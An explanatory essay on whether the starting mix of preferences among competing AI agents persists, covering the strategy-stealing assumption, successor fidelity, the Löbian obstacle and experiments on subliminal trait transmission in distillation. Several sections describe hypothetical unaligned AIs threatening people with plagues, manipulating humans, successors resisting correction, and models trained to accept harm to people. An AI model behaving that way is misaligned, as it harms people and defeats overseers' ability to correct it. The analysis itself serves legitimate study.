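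The theorem doesn't protect minorities, though. Taylor also described a game in which each player picks a password from a list, and the players who picked the most popular one share all the resources. Suppose there are 1,000 passwords and 100 players, 51 of whom secretly agree on a password chosen at random. The other 49 can only guess, so together they expect less than 0.1% of the resources, even though the game is symmetric and anyone can choose any password.

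Even the majority's guarantee can fall short of its starting share, as Stuart Armstrong noted in reply to Taylor. In one example, five players each hold one unit and pick red or blue. Everyone who picked the more common colour gives up their unit, and the players who picked the other colour divide the proceeds equally. Two allies pick one red and one blue. The other three lose everything if they all pick the same colour. If they split two to one, three units pass to the two players with the less common colour, one from each side, and each side finishes with 2.5 units. So the three players, who hold 60% of the resources, can't get more than half. The theorem guarantees them exactly half, since 60% is between a half and two thirds.

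In a world with 70% gardeners and 30% telescope-builders, the theorem guarantees two thirds for the gardeners but gives no guarantee for the telescope-builders. The claim that initial shares persist is stronger, because it also requires the telescope-builders to keep their 30%.

Taylor also pointed out that real strategies depend on an agent's circumstances, such as its location. An agent in empty space can't copy the plan of an agent beside a large energy source without changing it. She suggested treating an action as a rule that turns an agent's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources, but it isn't obvious how to infer such a rule from another agent's behaviour.

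### Christiano's assumption

In 2019, Christiano applied this reasoning to humans and machines. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an *unaligned* AI, one that doesn't want what humans want, controls the other 1%. If humans form 99 groups that are each as good as the AI at gaining influence, by symmetry we would expect them to end up with 99% of the influence over the future.

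The *strategy-stealing assumption* is that for any strategy an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of *flexible influence*. Flexible influence is resources or power whose final use can be decided later, which matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run.

Christiano supports the assumption by arguing that the long-run outcome depends on which preferences have influence and which outcomes are possible. What is possible depends mostly on access to distant stars. Faster colonisation would put more of them within reach, but present decisions speed up or delay colonisation by only decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. So unless they cause extinction, present actions mainly change how much influence each set of preferences has, and one side's gain is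 roughly another's loss.

Much of that weight comes from controlling resources, and ways of gathering resources are easy to copy. An aligned AI can follow the same business plan as an unaligned one and put the money into a different bank account. Favouring partners who share one's values is harder to copy because it works only if there are enough of them, so a majority can copy a minority that does this, but not vice versa.

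Some strategies don't involve gathering resources. In a parliament with obscure rules, a procedural trick might help one set of values and be useless for any other. The losers might be able to set up a different parliament, but Christiano wasn't sure this would always work. He admitted he had no clean argument for the assumption and treated it as a plausible default that he would drop if enough exceptions turned up. Readers of the essay were more doubtful. In a later poll, 23 of them estimated how likely the assumption is to be close enough to the truth to act on, and the median was 28%. Only four went above 50%.

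In the comments on the essay, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked what would happen if the unaligned AI's strategy were too well hidden or too complicated to copy. Christiano replied that his argument, like Nash's, involves no literal copying, because the aligned AI finds an equally good strategy for itself by using whatever planning procedure its rival used.

This reply departs from Taylor's proof, which requires the coalition to know its rivals' policy. In simple cases, the coalition doesn't need to know it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies when two sides are dividing a fixed total, everyone knows X, and there are finitely many possible actions. It implies that if a coalition can secure four fifths against any policy it can see, it has a single policy that secures four fifths against all of them. But when one side knows important facts that the other doesn't, the less informed side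 needs to see its rival's policy or discover the facts for itself.

### When some goals are easier to delegate

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thought the most important was the difficulty of *alignment*, which means building an AI that wants what its makers want. Suppose people can build extremely capable AIs, but every one wants paperclips. Building one is then an excellent strategy for people who want paperclips, but anyone else who copies it hands their resources to a rival. He also worried about people who don't try to solve the problem and give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

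Dai argued that careful design could cause a similar handicap. To keep an AI under control, people may want it to act only on instructions and short-term wishes that they understand. But a person playing chess against a superhuman opponent, for example, may know that the opponent is getting the better position and be unable to stop it without letting another machine choose every move. If humans insist on understanding each move, they lose to a machine that plans without that limit.

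Christiano answered that the instructions can be very broad, such as to gain influence that the user can use later and to keep the user in control of the AI. An AI that understood these instructions would notice when its rivals were collecting more useful resources and would do the same. Dai replied that an abstract argument for copying rivals doesn't provide a safe way to copy them. They didn't settle the question, which depends on whether an AI can plan far beyond its user's understanding while remaining under that user's control.

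Institutions can cause a similar problem. A government department or a company can pursue an agenda that none of its members chose. If large groups work much better when they have a number to maximise, organisations with measurable goals, such as building more telescopes, will outgrow those with goals that are hard to measure, such as making beautiful gardens. Christiano expected that a society dominated by such organisations might pursue generalised versions of short-term measures, since a purely short-term focus would tend to correct itself over a very long period.

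He was less worried about institutions than about AI, because institutions are weaker than they look. A company with 10,000 employees may be far more capable than any one person, but it depends on its employees and shareholders, and pays out most of its gains as wages and dividends. Companies often behave badly because influential people want the money. Bureaucracies are not very good at defending themselves against the humans around them.

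The essay also lists changes in human values from one generation to the next. Christiano guessed that he was about ten times less worried about these than about other kinds of value drift. His main reason was moral. Today's values exist only because many earlier generations gave way to the next, so he was inclined to do the same for later generations, who might also be closer to the truth than he was. A smaller reason was that he thought there was a good chance machines would make most decisions within 60 years, after which handing over to a new generation would be optional.

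### Humans as a weak point

Even a perfectly aligned AI might have to protect people. Humans want to stay alive, and they may need time to work out what they want and tell their AI. An AI that cares only about paperclips has no such burden. It could threaten to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems humans depend on, and an AI with humans to protect couldn't make an equivalent threat.

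The weakness arises partly because "do what this person wants" is a short instruction only while the person is available to ask. Once the person is dead, specifying the same goal takes an enormous amount of information. Christiano thought that as a last resort an AI could put people into storage and revive them later, though most people would hate a world in which that was necessary. He also noted that the imbalance could go the other way, because machines rely on complicated infrastructure that may be more fragile than an ecosystem.

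If an AI defines its goal as whatever a certain person wants, a rival can attack it by changing that person's mind rather than killing them. People could guard against manipulation by cutting themselves off, but they want to talk to one another and take part in the world, and any conversation could be used to manipulate them. An AI whose goal is simply to make paperclips has no comparable weakness.

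Persuasion can also favour some preferences when nobody is attacking anyone. As long as humans hold power, people with a message that spreads easily can recruit supporters faster than those whose values take a long time to explain. The two groups can get very different results even with the same writers and advertising. Copying a rival's campaign doesn't help if it works only because of what the rival believes.

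### Harm that everyone shares

Taylor's theorem requires a fixed total, but competitors can destroy part of what they are competing for. The simplest case is recklessness. Suppose a group with 1% of all resources can double its share at everyone else's expense by using a machine that has a 10% chance of destroying the world. If the group values resources in proportion to their amount, using the machine is worthwhile, because the group's expected share rises from 1% to 0.9 × 2% = 1.8%. Everyone else bears nearly all the risk.

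The other 99% could form groups of the same size and build machines of their own. If all 100 groups did this, their gains would cancel out, and the world's chance of surviving would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If only one group is willing to gamble, and it can double its share six times in a row, the world has about a 53% chance of surviving, and if it does, the group ends up with 64% of the resources. The majority can copy the action but can't get the same benefit from it. As Lukas Finnveden observed in the comments on Christiano's essay, small groups have less reason to help prevent a common disaster, yet gain just as much when others prevent it.

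Christiano didn't think recklessness mattered much, since it seems much easier to wipe everyone out on purpose than by accident. Dai pointed out that some people might want to wipe everyone out, for example to end all suffering. Christiano agreed that agents who want an empty universe have an advantage.

Dai later gave an example in which the assumption fails for agents that care only about consequences. Agents A and B compete for a prize that only one can win. B values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. A also values its own victory at 3, but it values B's victory at 2, because that is far better than the prize being destroyed. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying the prize. If A passes, B gets the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

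On B's turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing only 1.5, so B will press. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, compared with 1.8 for pressing and 2 for surrendering. A therefore surrenders, and B wins everything without taking any risk.

The result comes entirely from the difference in preferences. If B also valued A's victory at 2, passing would be worth 2.5 to B, so it would pass. A would then pass too, and each would win half the time. A can see exactly what B is doing and has its own button, but it can't gain by copying B because it cares about what the button might destroy. Threats work similarly.

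For agents that care mainly about long-run resources, though, the contest is close to unit-sum once humans can reliably build aligned AI, because the main thing left to fight over is a nearly fixed stock of matter and energy. The most commonly mentioned exception is *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical process that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. An agent with very few resources might be able to start it.

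Dai thought there were more exceptions than this. A major war could destroy much of what the sides were fighting over, and the possibility of war changes the strategic situation even if nobody fights. Some physical processes might make one large store of matter worth more than the same amount split into small ones, so the total value would depend on how the owners divide it. Settlers racing for distant galaxies might burn much of what they own to get there first. How far the reply succeeds therefore depends on physics that nobody has worked out.

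### Two kinds of bad competition

Competition can be wasteful without changing who wins. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished competition that leaves everybody worse off from competition that puts particular preferences at a disadvantage. An arms race between two similar countries is the first kind. Both would rather have smaller arsenals, so both would welcome an enforceable agreement.

A small model of Dai's shows how this can leave shares untouched. Two agents each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. Each can burn part of what it owns to speed up its expansion, and each one's share of the new galaxy equals its share of the total burned. If agent A burns a and agent B burns b, A finishes with

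(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

Each agent's best choice, given the other's, is to burn a quarter of a galaxy in the race. They split the new galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 of a galaxy each, when they could have had a whole one each by agreeing not to race. The race destroys a quarter of their combined resources, but each agent still has half of what remains.

Now suppose B cares only half as much about keeping its part of the old galaxy. By the same calculation, A burns about 0.22 of a galaxy and B burns about 0.44. B wins two thirds of the new galaxy, even though it started with no more than A and has no better technology. Both would still benefit from agreeing not to race, but B has little reason to accept an even split because it knows it would win two thirds by racing.

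Coordination may not remove the disadvantage. It can stop agents from wasting resources they all want to keep, but agents that would do worse without an agreement usually get worse terms. In some cases, no agreement may be possible. Carlsmith's main example is an agent that cares only about expansion and doesn't mind burning galaxies as long as it keeps growing. He thought solving this might require preventing such agents from arising or becoming powerful, and he found the amount of control involved frightening.

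Coordination can favour some preferences over others, as Christiano recognised. A thousand telescope-builders that all want as many telescopes as possible can pool their resources and trust whichever of them is best placed to act, while a thousand gardeners with different ideas about gardens have to negotiate, monitor one another, and compromise. Taylor's proof reduces this problem, because the gardeners only need to form teams as large and as united as the group they're competing with. But if every gardener wants something different, even teams of that size may be hard to form.

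Christiano expected the difficulty to fade, because every wasteful arrangement has an alternative that everyone would prefer, and capable agents should eventually find it. Dai doubted this would be easy even in the long run, especially for agents separated by cosmic distances.

### Means that an agent won't use

An agent can also be unable to copy a strategy because it objects to the strategy itself. Carlsmith's example is a contest between a paperclip-maker that is willing to lie, cheat and steal and an agent that isn't. The size of the disadvantage depends on the kind of objection. An agent that merely dislikes lying can tell a few lies now for the sake of the good it expects to do later, but one that refuses to lie under any circumstances can't. A moral constraint can also be an advantage, because others may be more willing to deal with an agent that they know won't cheat them.

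Some competitive strategies might do more harm than later gains could make up for. The most efficient way to run an economy might involve vast numbers of suffering minds or a brutal form of government. Carlsmith noted that liberal societies have competed well for about a hundred years, but that record covers only a tiny sample of the political systems that could exist. Dai suggested that a rival might choose a strategy that causes suffering precisely because others would refuse to copy it. Christiano wasn't sure that this was possible.

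Copying can also destroy what an agent wants. If a gardener copies a telescope-builder that paves over a rainforest to make room for factories, it will have just as many factories, but it may lose the orchids it meant to grow. Flexible influence is less useful to agents that want to preserve something that already exists. Dai raised this point but set it aside because Christiano was thinking of an early period in which agents would use up very little of the universe. The problem is more serious for an agent whose preferences are about Earth.

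An agent that stops to think can also fall behind one that doesn't. Carlsmith imagined agents that adopt a cruel strategy without asking whether they approve of it, and would give it up if they did ask. A cautious agent loses time by asking, and may then reject the strategy.

Under the strategy-stealing argument, agents should gather resources first and decide how to use them later. Dai's more unusual worry about this delay was that some decisions may be valuable only if an agent makes them early in its thinking, before it has worked out how others will respond. A commitment in a bargaining contest with another civilisation could be one such decision. Finnveden suggested that only thinking about bargaining makes it too late for these decisions, so an agent could safely spend centuries improving its computers. It could also hand the decisions to an AI that had never learned what the agent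 had found out in the meantime.

The last two items in Christiano's list are unusual starting beliefs and preferences about the near future. Both closely resemble the differences in beliefs and patience that change investors' wealth. Christiano treated short-term preferences as making an agent lose some influence once, without affecting the later contest. Dai objected that a single loss could still include much of the universe's value, if people would have cared more about the long term after thinking it through.

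### Which failures would outlast humans

Several of these problems exist only because humans are slow, fragile and easy to influence. A superintelligence with its own preferences doesn't need to keep a person alive to remember what it wants, and nobody can change its goal by persuading a human. The problem of controlling a machine that nobody fully understands also disappears if the machine acts for itself.

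A superintelligence that settles many star systems would still have to make sure that its copies, successors or subordinates want what it wants. If it can copy itself exactly, a hard-to-measure goal such as making beautiful gardens is no handicap, because every copy can judge a garden as well as the original. If it has to build different kinds of machines and check their work, building telescopes may still be an easier goal to pursue, because the results are easier to measure. An agent that doesn't care what its successors want could skip the checking.

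Carlsmith distinguishes the burden of getting an AI to pursue a given goal from the burden of having that goal. Better engineering could remove the first burden but not the second. However intelligent it becomes, an agent that refuses to cause suffering has fewer options than one that doesn't care. An agent that fears destroying the world still can't gain from reckless gambles, and one that loves existing forests still can't burn them for fuel. The need for reflection is a less certain disadvantage. Superintelligences may have worked out what they want long before a contest starts, but in a close race even they might lose something by stopping to think.

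These lasting differences don't always matter. If the best way to gather resources is harmless and leaves almost everything intact, the gardener gives up nothing by using it. The strategy-stealing assumption is then nearly true for agents that care about resources in the distant future, even if their goals have nothing else in common. It becomes less accurate as the winning strategies become more destructive, dangerous or cruel.

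The human problems could still determine who starts with what. If humans lose half of their resources while learning to build aligned AI, every later share changes, even if no preference has an advantage afterwards. This loss counts against the claim that initial shares persist if we measure them when the first superintelligences appear, but it is part of how the initial shares came about if we measure them after humans have finished handing over control. But if a gardener grows slightly more slowly than a telescope-builder because of what it refuses to do, it keeps falling further behind for as long as they compete, whichever starting date we choose.

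## Can preferences pass unchanged to copies and successors?

A superintelligence that wants gardens but copies the telescope-builders' strategy may spend thousands of years gathering energy and land before it plants anything. By then, the agent in charge will probably be a copy, a successor or a heavily rebuilt version of the original. If that agent no longer wants gardens, none will appear, even though the original copied the strategy successfully. *Successor fidelity* is how closely the preferences of copies and successors match those of the agent that made them.

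Most capable agents have a strong reason to want their preferences passed on accurately. An agent that wants gardens, for example, judges any proposed change to its preferences by the preferences it has now. It can predict that a version of itself that wants telescopes will plant fewer gardens, so it will normally refuse the change, just as it would refuse to give away its land.

Whether preferences pass unchanged to copies and successors depends on how the agent works. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes an agent that wants a high reading from a reward signal and so gains by taking control of the signal. An agent that uses its current goal to evaluate the predicted results of each plan has no such incentive, because it predicts that tampering would lead to worse results by that goal. Other designs are indifferent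 to their own survival. A *quantilizer*, for example, picks at random from the best 1% or so of a set of actions it has reason to trust, which limits the damage if its goal is slightly wrong, but it has no special reason to build successors that choose in the same cautious way.

### Copying the bits

An agent made of software can store its preferences as digital information, keep several copies, and repair any copy that differs from the others. Suppose each of three copies gets one bit in a million wrong, independently of the other two. The agent takes a majority vote on every bit. The vote fails only if at least two copies are wrong about the same bit. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of failure is about

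3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3/1,000,000,000,000,

or three errors in a trillion bits. A file of a trillion bits takes up 125 gigabytes. A single copy would contain about a million errors, and the repaired version would contain about three.

The agent has to keep comparing the copies. If bits flip at the same rate every year and nobody compares the copies for a million years, about 43% of the bits in each copy will be wrong, and a vote at that point will hardly help. A vote every year keeps the error rate after a million years down to about three bits in a million. Seven copies would fit in less than a terabyte, and with a yearly vote, the chance that even one of the trillion bits is wrong after a million years is about 1 in 30,000.

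These figures assume that errors are independent. A fault in the copying software that makes the same mistake in every copy, at a rate of one bit in a billion, would produce over 300 times as many errors as the three-way vote lets through. Making more copies with the same software wouldn't fix these errors. The agent would need different hardware and software for different copies, and protection against rivals who might try to alter all the copies at once.

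Natural selection relies on variation, much of which comes from copying errors. An agent that can design its own hardware has little use for these errors because it can search for improvements deliberately. It can therefore make random mutation extremely rare while giving up almost nothing.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to perfectly preserve detailed specifications of many different values far into the future. They argue that it would also make it possible to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

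The institutions are harder to secure than the files, because somebody has to interpret the values in situations that the original writers never imagined. After the writers of a human constitution die, judges have to guess what they meant. The proposed safeguard is for a machine institution to keep complete copies of the minds that understood the original goal. If later versions disagreed about what the goal required, they could start up one of the originals, explain the case to it and compare its answer with theirs.

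Finnveden and his co-authors claimed that preserving preferences is technically feasible, but an agent that takes all these precautions might still struggle to keep up with one that doesn't.

### The same file in a different mind

Copying an entire agent onto identical hardware should preserve its preferences. But an agent that never changes will fall behind rivals that improve themselves. Once it starts to redesign its own mind, perfectly copying the file that stores its preferences is no longer enough to preserve them, because the file's effect on the agent's behavior depends on the rest of its mind.

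An agent could more easily pass its goals unchanged to a successor if it kept them in a separate component, which it could leave alone while rebuilding everything else. But powerful agents may not have such a component. Today's neural networks store knowledge, skills and tendencies in the same huge set of numbers, and nobody can simply extract the goals.

Even a cleanly separated goal can change in meaning as knowledge grows. Suppose a gardener's file describes a garden as a place where plants grow, and its successors learn to simulate gardens down to every leaf, using a thousandth of the energy real ones need. Two successors could read the same description, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether simulated gardens count.

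The gardener could ask a stored original. But the original might not understand the question until the successor had taught it a lot, and that teaching could affect its answer. *Embedded Agency* explains that the earlier agent has to judge the reliability of something smarter than itself, while the successor has to act in situations its maker couldn't have understood and still respect goals it may recognize as inconsistent.

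Small mistakes in describing a goal can also have large effects. Suppose the gardener can't define beauty and asks its successor for as many flowering species as possible. The number of species is a fair guide to beauty among ordinary gardens, but a successor that can build almost anything may fill warehouses with a million species in test tubes. This is *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once somebody optimises for it. A more capable successor searches further for extreme ways to score well, so an error that did little harm in one generation could be disastrous in the next.

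### Can an agent prove that its successor is safe?

An agent that wants to be certain its successor will protect its goal might demand a mathematical proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this idea in 2013 and found that Löb's theorem, a result from logic, was an obstacle.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives a form of Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can do basic arithmetic. Such a system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" only when it can prove X itself.

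The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Construct a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then X".
2. If S is provable, the system can prove both S and the fact that S is provable. Together these give X, so X is provable too. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves □S → □X.
3. Now suppose the system also proves □X → X. Combining this with the previous step gives □S → X, which is exactly what S means. So the system has proved S.
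4. Since it has proved S, it can also prove that S is provable. By S, it follows that X is true, so the system has proved X.

If a system can prove that any proof it finds of 0 = 1 would be correct, it can also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

Suppose a gardener acts only after proving that the action will keep its gardens safe. It wants to build a smarter successor that uses the same logic and follows the same rule. The gardener knows that the successor will act only after finding a proof, but to conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it also has to know that whatever the successor proves is true. Because the two share the same logic, Löb's theorem prevents the gardener from proving that in general. It can trust the successor's proofs only for actions that it can already prove safe itself. The gardener would therefore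 have to work out in advance what its successor might do, which defeats much of the purpose of building something smarter.

An AI could avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker logic, since a logical system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. The successor would then need to give its own successor an even weaker logic, and so on. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls this sequence of ever weaker logics the *Löbian obstacle*.

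The theorem only prevents a certain kind of agent from obtaining a certain kind of proof. It doesn't make the successor unsafe or imply that preferences will drift. If the gardener's logic is sound, the successor's proofs are as reliable as the gardener's own.

There are several ways to avoid the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions in which each agent in an infinite sequence can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of logical strength. Another way is to change the rules of inference that the four steps rely on. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and offers two alternatives that avoid the problem.

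A careless solution can make an agent trust its future self too much. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes, and simply assumes that its future self will do whatever is necessary. Every day it can leave the job until tomorrow, so it never presses the button. *Embedded Agency* calls this the procrastination paradox. An agent needs some justified trust in its future self, but Löb's theorem rules out unlimited trust.

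Most agents will probably rely on probabilities anyway. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that proofs about the physical world are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because they depend on assumptions about that world, such as that the agent's memory is accurate. And Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, as *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts.

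Demski and his co-authors looked for cases in which an agent trusts a later version of itself, meaning that it wouldn't choose to modify that version if given the chance. They studied agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. If only an agent's outward behaviour affects how well it does, an agent that chooses its plan for every possible situation at once never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself.

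The proof is simple, because the agent could achieve anything it could get by modifying itself just by planning to behave that way from the start. But no realistic agent can choose its responses to every situation in advance. For an agent that makes one choice at a time, Demski and colleagues also had to assume that its separate choices already fit together well. They called the result unsatisfying because this comes close to assuming that the agent trusts its own decisions.

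Competition might also violate the condition that only outward behaviour matters. If thinking takes time and energy, an agent can fall behind its rivals just because it thinks more carefully, even if it eventually does the same things.

An agent that can't prove a redesign will preserve its preferences has to accept some risk each time, and these risks add up. If every redesign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing its preferences in an important way, they have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 redesigns. For a 99% chance of surviving a million redesigns, the risk each time would have to be about 1 in 100 million. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves with every redesign because the agent keeps getting better at checking, the total risk never goes above 2%.

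The agent can also limit the harm from a mistake. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting a new agent think but not act, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. Stored originals could help identify a successor whose preferences had changed. Correcting the successor would be harder than correcting a corrupted bit, because it would have a reason to resist, so it would be safer to test the successor before giving it much power.

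### What careful agents pay

People disagree about whether competition will ever stop shaping preferences. Much of the disagreement comes down to three steps:

1. Some preferences help an agent compete. Agents that enjoy hard work, for example, will tend to outgrow agents that enjoy leisure.
2. A capable agent can work as hard as its rivals now and enjoy its leisure later.
3. Making sure that the later agent still wants leisure has a cost, which an agent that is happy with any successor can avoid.

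The last step applies to more than redesign. An agent that worries about being changed by new experiences may explore less, and one that doubts its copies' loyalty may make fewer of them or use more resources to monitor them. Countries have often lost control of their colonies, but some colonies became very powerful and gave their parent countries a lasting influence that more cautious countries never had.

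Only the extra work of passing preferences on unchanged matters here, because every agent has to test whether a new design works, whatever the agent wants. Careful agents also have to establish what the new design will do with its abilities.

If they pay for this only once, it makes little difference. Suppose gardeners start with 70% of all resources and spend a tenth of what they have on developing a reliable method of checking. Their share falls to about 68% and then stays there. Paying at every redesign is much worse. If each check costs a fraction f of the gardeners' resources, their holdings relative to those of careless agents shrink by a factor of (1 − f)ⁿ after n redesigns. Starting from 70%, they would end up with these shares:

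| Cost of each check | After 100 redesigns | After 1,000 redesigns | After 10,000 redesigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of resources | 46% | 0.01% | practically nothing |
| 0.1% | 68% | 46% | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 70% | 68% | 46% |

The gardeners' losses depend roughly on the resources each check uses multiplied by the number of checks. They lose very little if this product is below about 10%, and nearly everything if it reaches several hundred per cent.

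Checking a new design may set the gardeners back partly by delaying its adoption. Suppose a design raises growth from 10% a year to 11%, and checking it takes five weeks. The gardeners lose about 0.1% of their resources relative to a rival that adopts the design immediately. If the design doubles growth to 20%, they lose about 1% from the same delay. So they lose the most from checking when improvements are large and frequent.

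There are good reasons to expect checking to take a smaller share of an agent's resources over time. Agents could develop the theory and tools once and reuse them. A design needs checking only once, however many identical copies the agent makes, so an agent that settles a million star systems with the same design needs one check and many file comparisons. If a check takes a fixed amount of resources, its share also shrinks as the agent grows. If the first check uses 1% of the agent's resources, and those resources double before each new check, all the checks together use about 2%, and the gardeners keep almost all of their 70%.

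But the resources needed for a check may not stay fixed. More powerful minds may be harder to understand, and if the resources needed grow as fast as the agent's total, each check will still take 1% of that total. The old tools may be useless on a completely new kind of mind. Fixed requirements also favour large groups. If gardeners hold 70% of everything and orchid-lovers hold 0.1%, a check that takes 0.01% of the gardeners' resources takes 7% of the orchid-lovers', unless they can share the work with others.

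Selection favours indifference about successors' preferences only if the successors inherit that indifference, and a careless agent that doesn't check can't be sure they will. Some of its successors may want something specific and insist on passing it on.

Suppose careful gardeners and careless agents each start with half of all resources, and checking lowers the gardeners' annual growth rate by 1 percentage point. Each year, 2% of the careless agents' resources pass to successors that turn out to be careful about something else, and checking slows these successors' growth by the same amount. The careless group then grows 1 percentage point a year more slowly than the gardeners, and its share eventually becomes negligible. The gardeners' share falls from a half and levels off at a third, with the newly careful agents holding the rest. If only 0.5% a year passes to careful successors, the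 careless group grows faster than the gardeners, whose share falls towards zero.

So carelessness has a lasting advantage only if it saves more growth than it loses when careless agents produce successors that aren't careless. This could easily happen if carelessness is a simple trait that survives most redesigns. Competition might also favour agents that preserve a few broad features of themselves and let the rest vary, because that would take fewer resources than preserving everything.

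Checking that each redesign preserves an agent's preferences uses resources, but these losses stop adding up if agents run out of useful redesigns. A world that reaches the best possible designs after a few hundred steps could keep its mix of preferences even if the losses at each step were fairly large. If there is always another kind of mind worth building, even small losses may eventually decide which preferences survive.

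### Traits that pass between today's models

Nobody can measure how much a superintelligence would have to give up to pass on its preferences unchanged. The closest experiments study *distillation*, in which developers train one language model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. They do this to pass on skills, but the student can also pick up other traits.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a surprising example, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before this training.

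Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions before the question. In one test, a student model that had learned from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt included the same standard instruction as in training. Without that instruction, it mentioned them in only 13%, compared with 9% before training.

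Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got a different result with much smaller models. Preferences passed from teacher to student even when they trained the whole student model or when the two models had different architectures. But the effect was far weaker between different models. When the teacher and student started as the same model from the Pythia family, 97% of students developed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in the comparison group, with a typical increase among them of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and less than 1 point.

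Teacher models with stronger preferences didn't always pass them on more strongly. When Tang and colleagues wrote the teacher's training documents in the first person, the teacher's preference became stronger, but its students picked up less of it. Some versions of a model were also good at passing on preferences but poor at picking them up, or the reverse.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested a preference closer to a real decision than a favourite animal is. They trained one teacher model to accept risks of harm to people in order to get a job done and another to avoid them. Both teachers answered the same science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen trained smaller students, built on different base models, on only the correct answers. In later scenarios unrelated to those questions, one student chose to avoid harm 59% of the time if it had learned from the harm-avoiding teacher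 and 31% of the time if it had learned from the other. With a different pair of teachers, some students showed almost no effect.

Part of the influence came from a few ordinary-looking words. Tang and Yen identified the places where the two teachers would have chosen different next words, about 2% of the total, and excluded them from training. This reduced the gap between the two students from 28 percentage points to 20 in one model and from 23 to about 10 in another. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that a similar exclusion weakened transmission, but that transmission still increased strongly with more training data.

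The losses in these experiments are not a forecast for superintelligences. A developer who wants an exact copy of a model can copy its weights instead of distilling it. The teachers also weren't trying to pass on their preferences, and nobody compared the students with the originals and corrected the differences, as a superintelligence could. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that measured values shift between successive releases in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, but this isn't a forecast either, because human developers choose how to train each release and may not want to keep the previous model's values.

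The experiments give more reason to worry about unintended inheritance. If superintelligences train successors partly on data their rivals produced, a successor could acquire some of a rival's preferences from material that looks harmless. A careful agent would then have to check the source of its training data as well as the successor's design, or do without data that a careless agent would use.

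## How much selection happens before preferences become stable?

Anyone who claims that the initial mix of preferences decides the long run has to say which date counts as the beginning. Suppose gardeners hold 70% of all resources when the first superintelligences appear, but only 40% ten years later, by which time every agent has learned to pass on its preferences intact. If the mix then stays the same forever, the initial mix lasted if we count from the later date but not if we count from the earlier one, even though the events are the same.

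The later starting date doesn't explain the 40%. If the gardeners fell behind because the telescope-builders were better at grabbing land, selection shaped the outcome before that date.

### Early and late selection

A thread on the forum LessWrong, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?*, dealt with this early period in discussing whether AI systems might care about humans just enough to spare them.

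Eli Tyre argued that competition could wear away such a small preference. Early AI systems will differ in how much they care about humans and how careful they are about creating new AIs. Systems that are better at seizing resources, and that build successors with the same tendency, will multiply. After many generations, the population will have whatever values worked best in those early days, and those values will then shape the universe.

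Another participant replied with a version of the strategy-stealing argument. An agent that cares mainly about long-run power can do whatever is necessary to keep it, so it can compete with anyone and still care a little about humans. Selection would then not favor agents that lack this concern.

In response, Tyre distinguished selection for useful values from selection for patience and strategic skill. An agent can do well because its values happen to help it compete, or because it plans so well that its values make no difference. A short-sighted agent acts directly on its values, so they affect how fast it grows. Tyre expected, without much confidence, that the earliest systems would be about as short-sighted and inconsistent as humans. Selection would therefore act more on values at first and more on strategic skill later.

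Both sides could be right about different periods, and the outcome depends on how many generations pass before the skilled planners arrive. Suppose agents that like seizing resources start with 10% of the total, and their holdings grow 5% more per generation than everyone else's. They have about 15% after ten generations and about 94% after 100. The original mix is therefore still recognisable if preferences stop affecting growth after ten generations, but it has almost disappeared if they stop after 100.

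Very small preferences may be safer than Tyre's argument suggests, because acting on them takes so few resources. An agent that spends a millionth of its resources on humans each generation loses only about 1% of its holdings relative to its rivals over 10,000 generations. The danger is that keeping humans alive could suddenly take far more. If an all-out race for energy overheated the Earth, humans might need enormous shelters to survive, and an agent willing to spend only a millionth of its resources on them wouldn't build those shelters.

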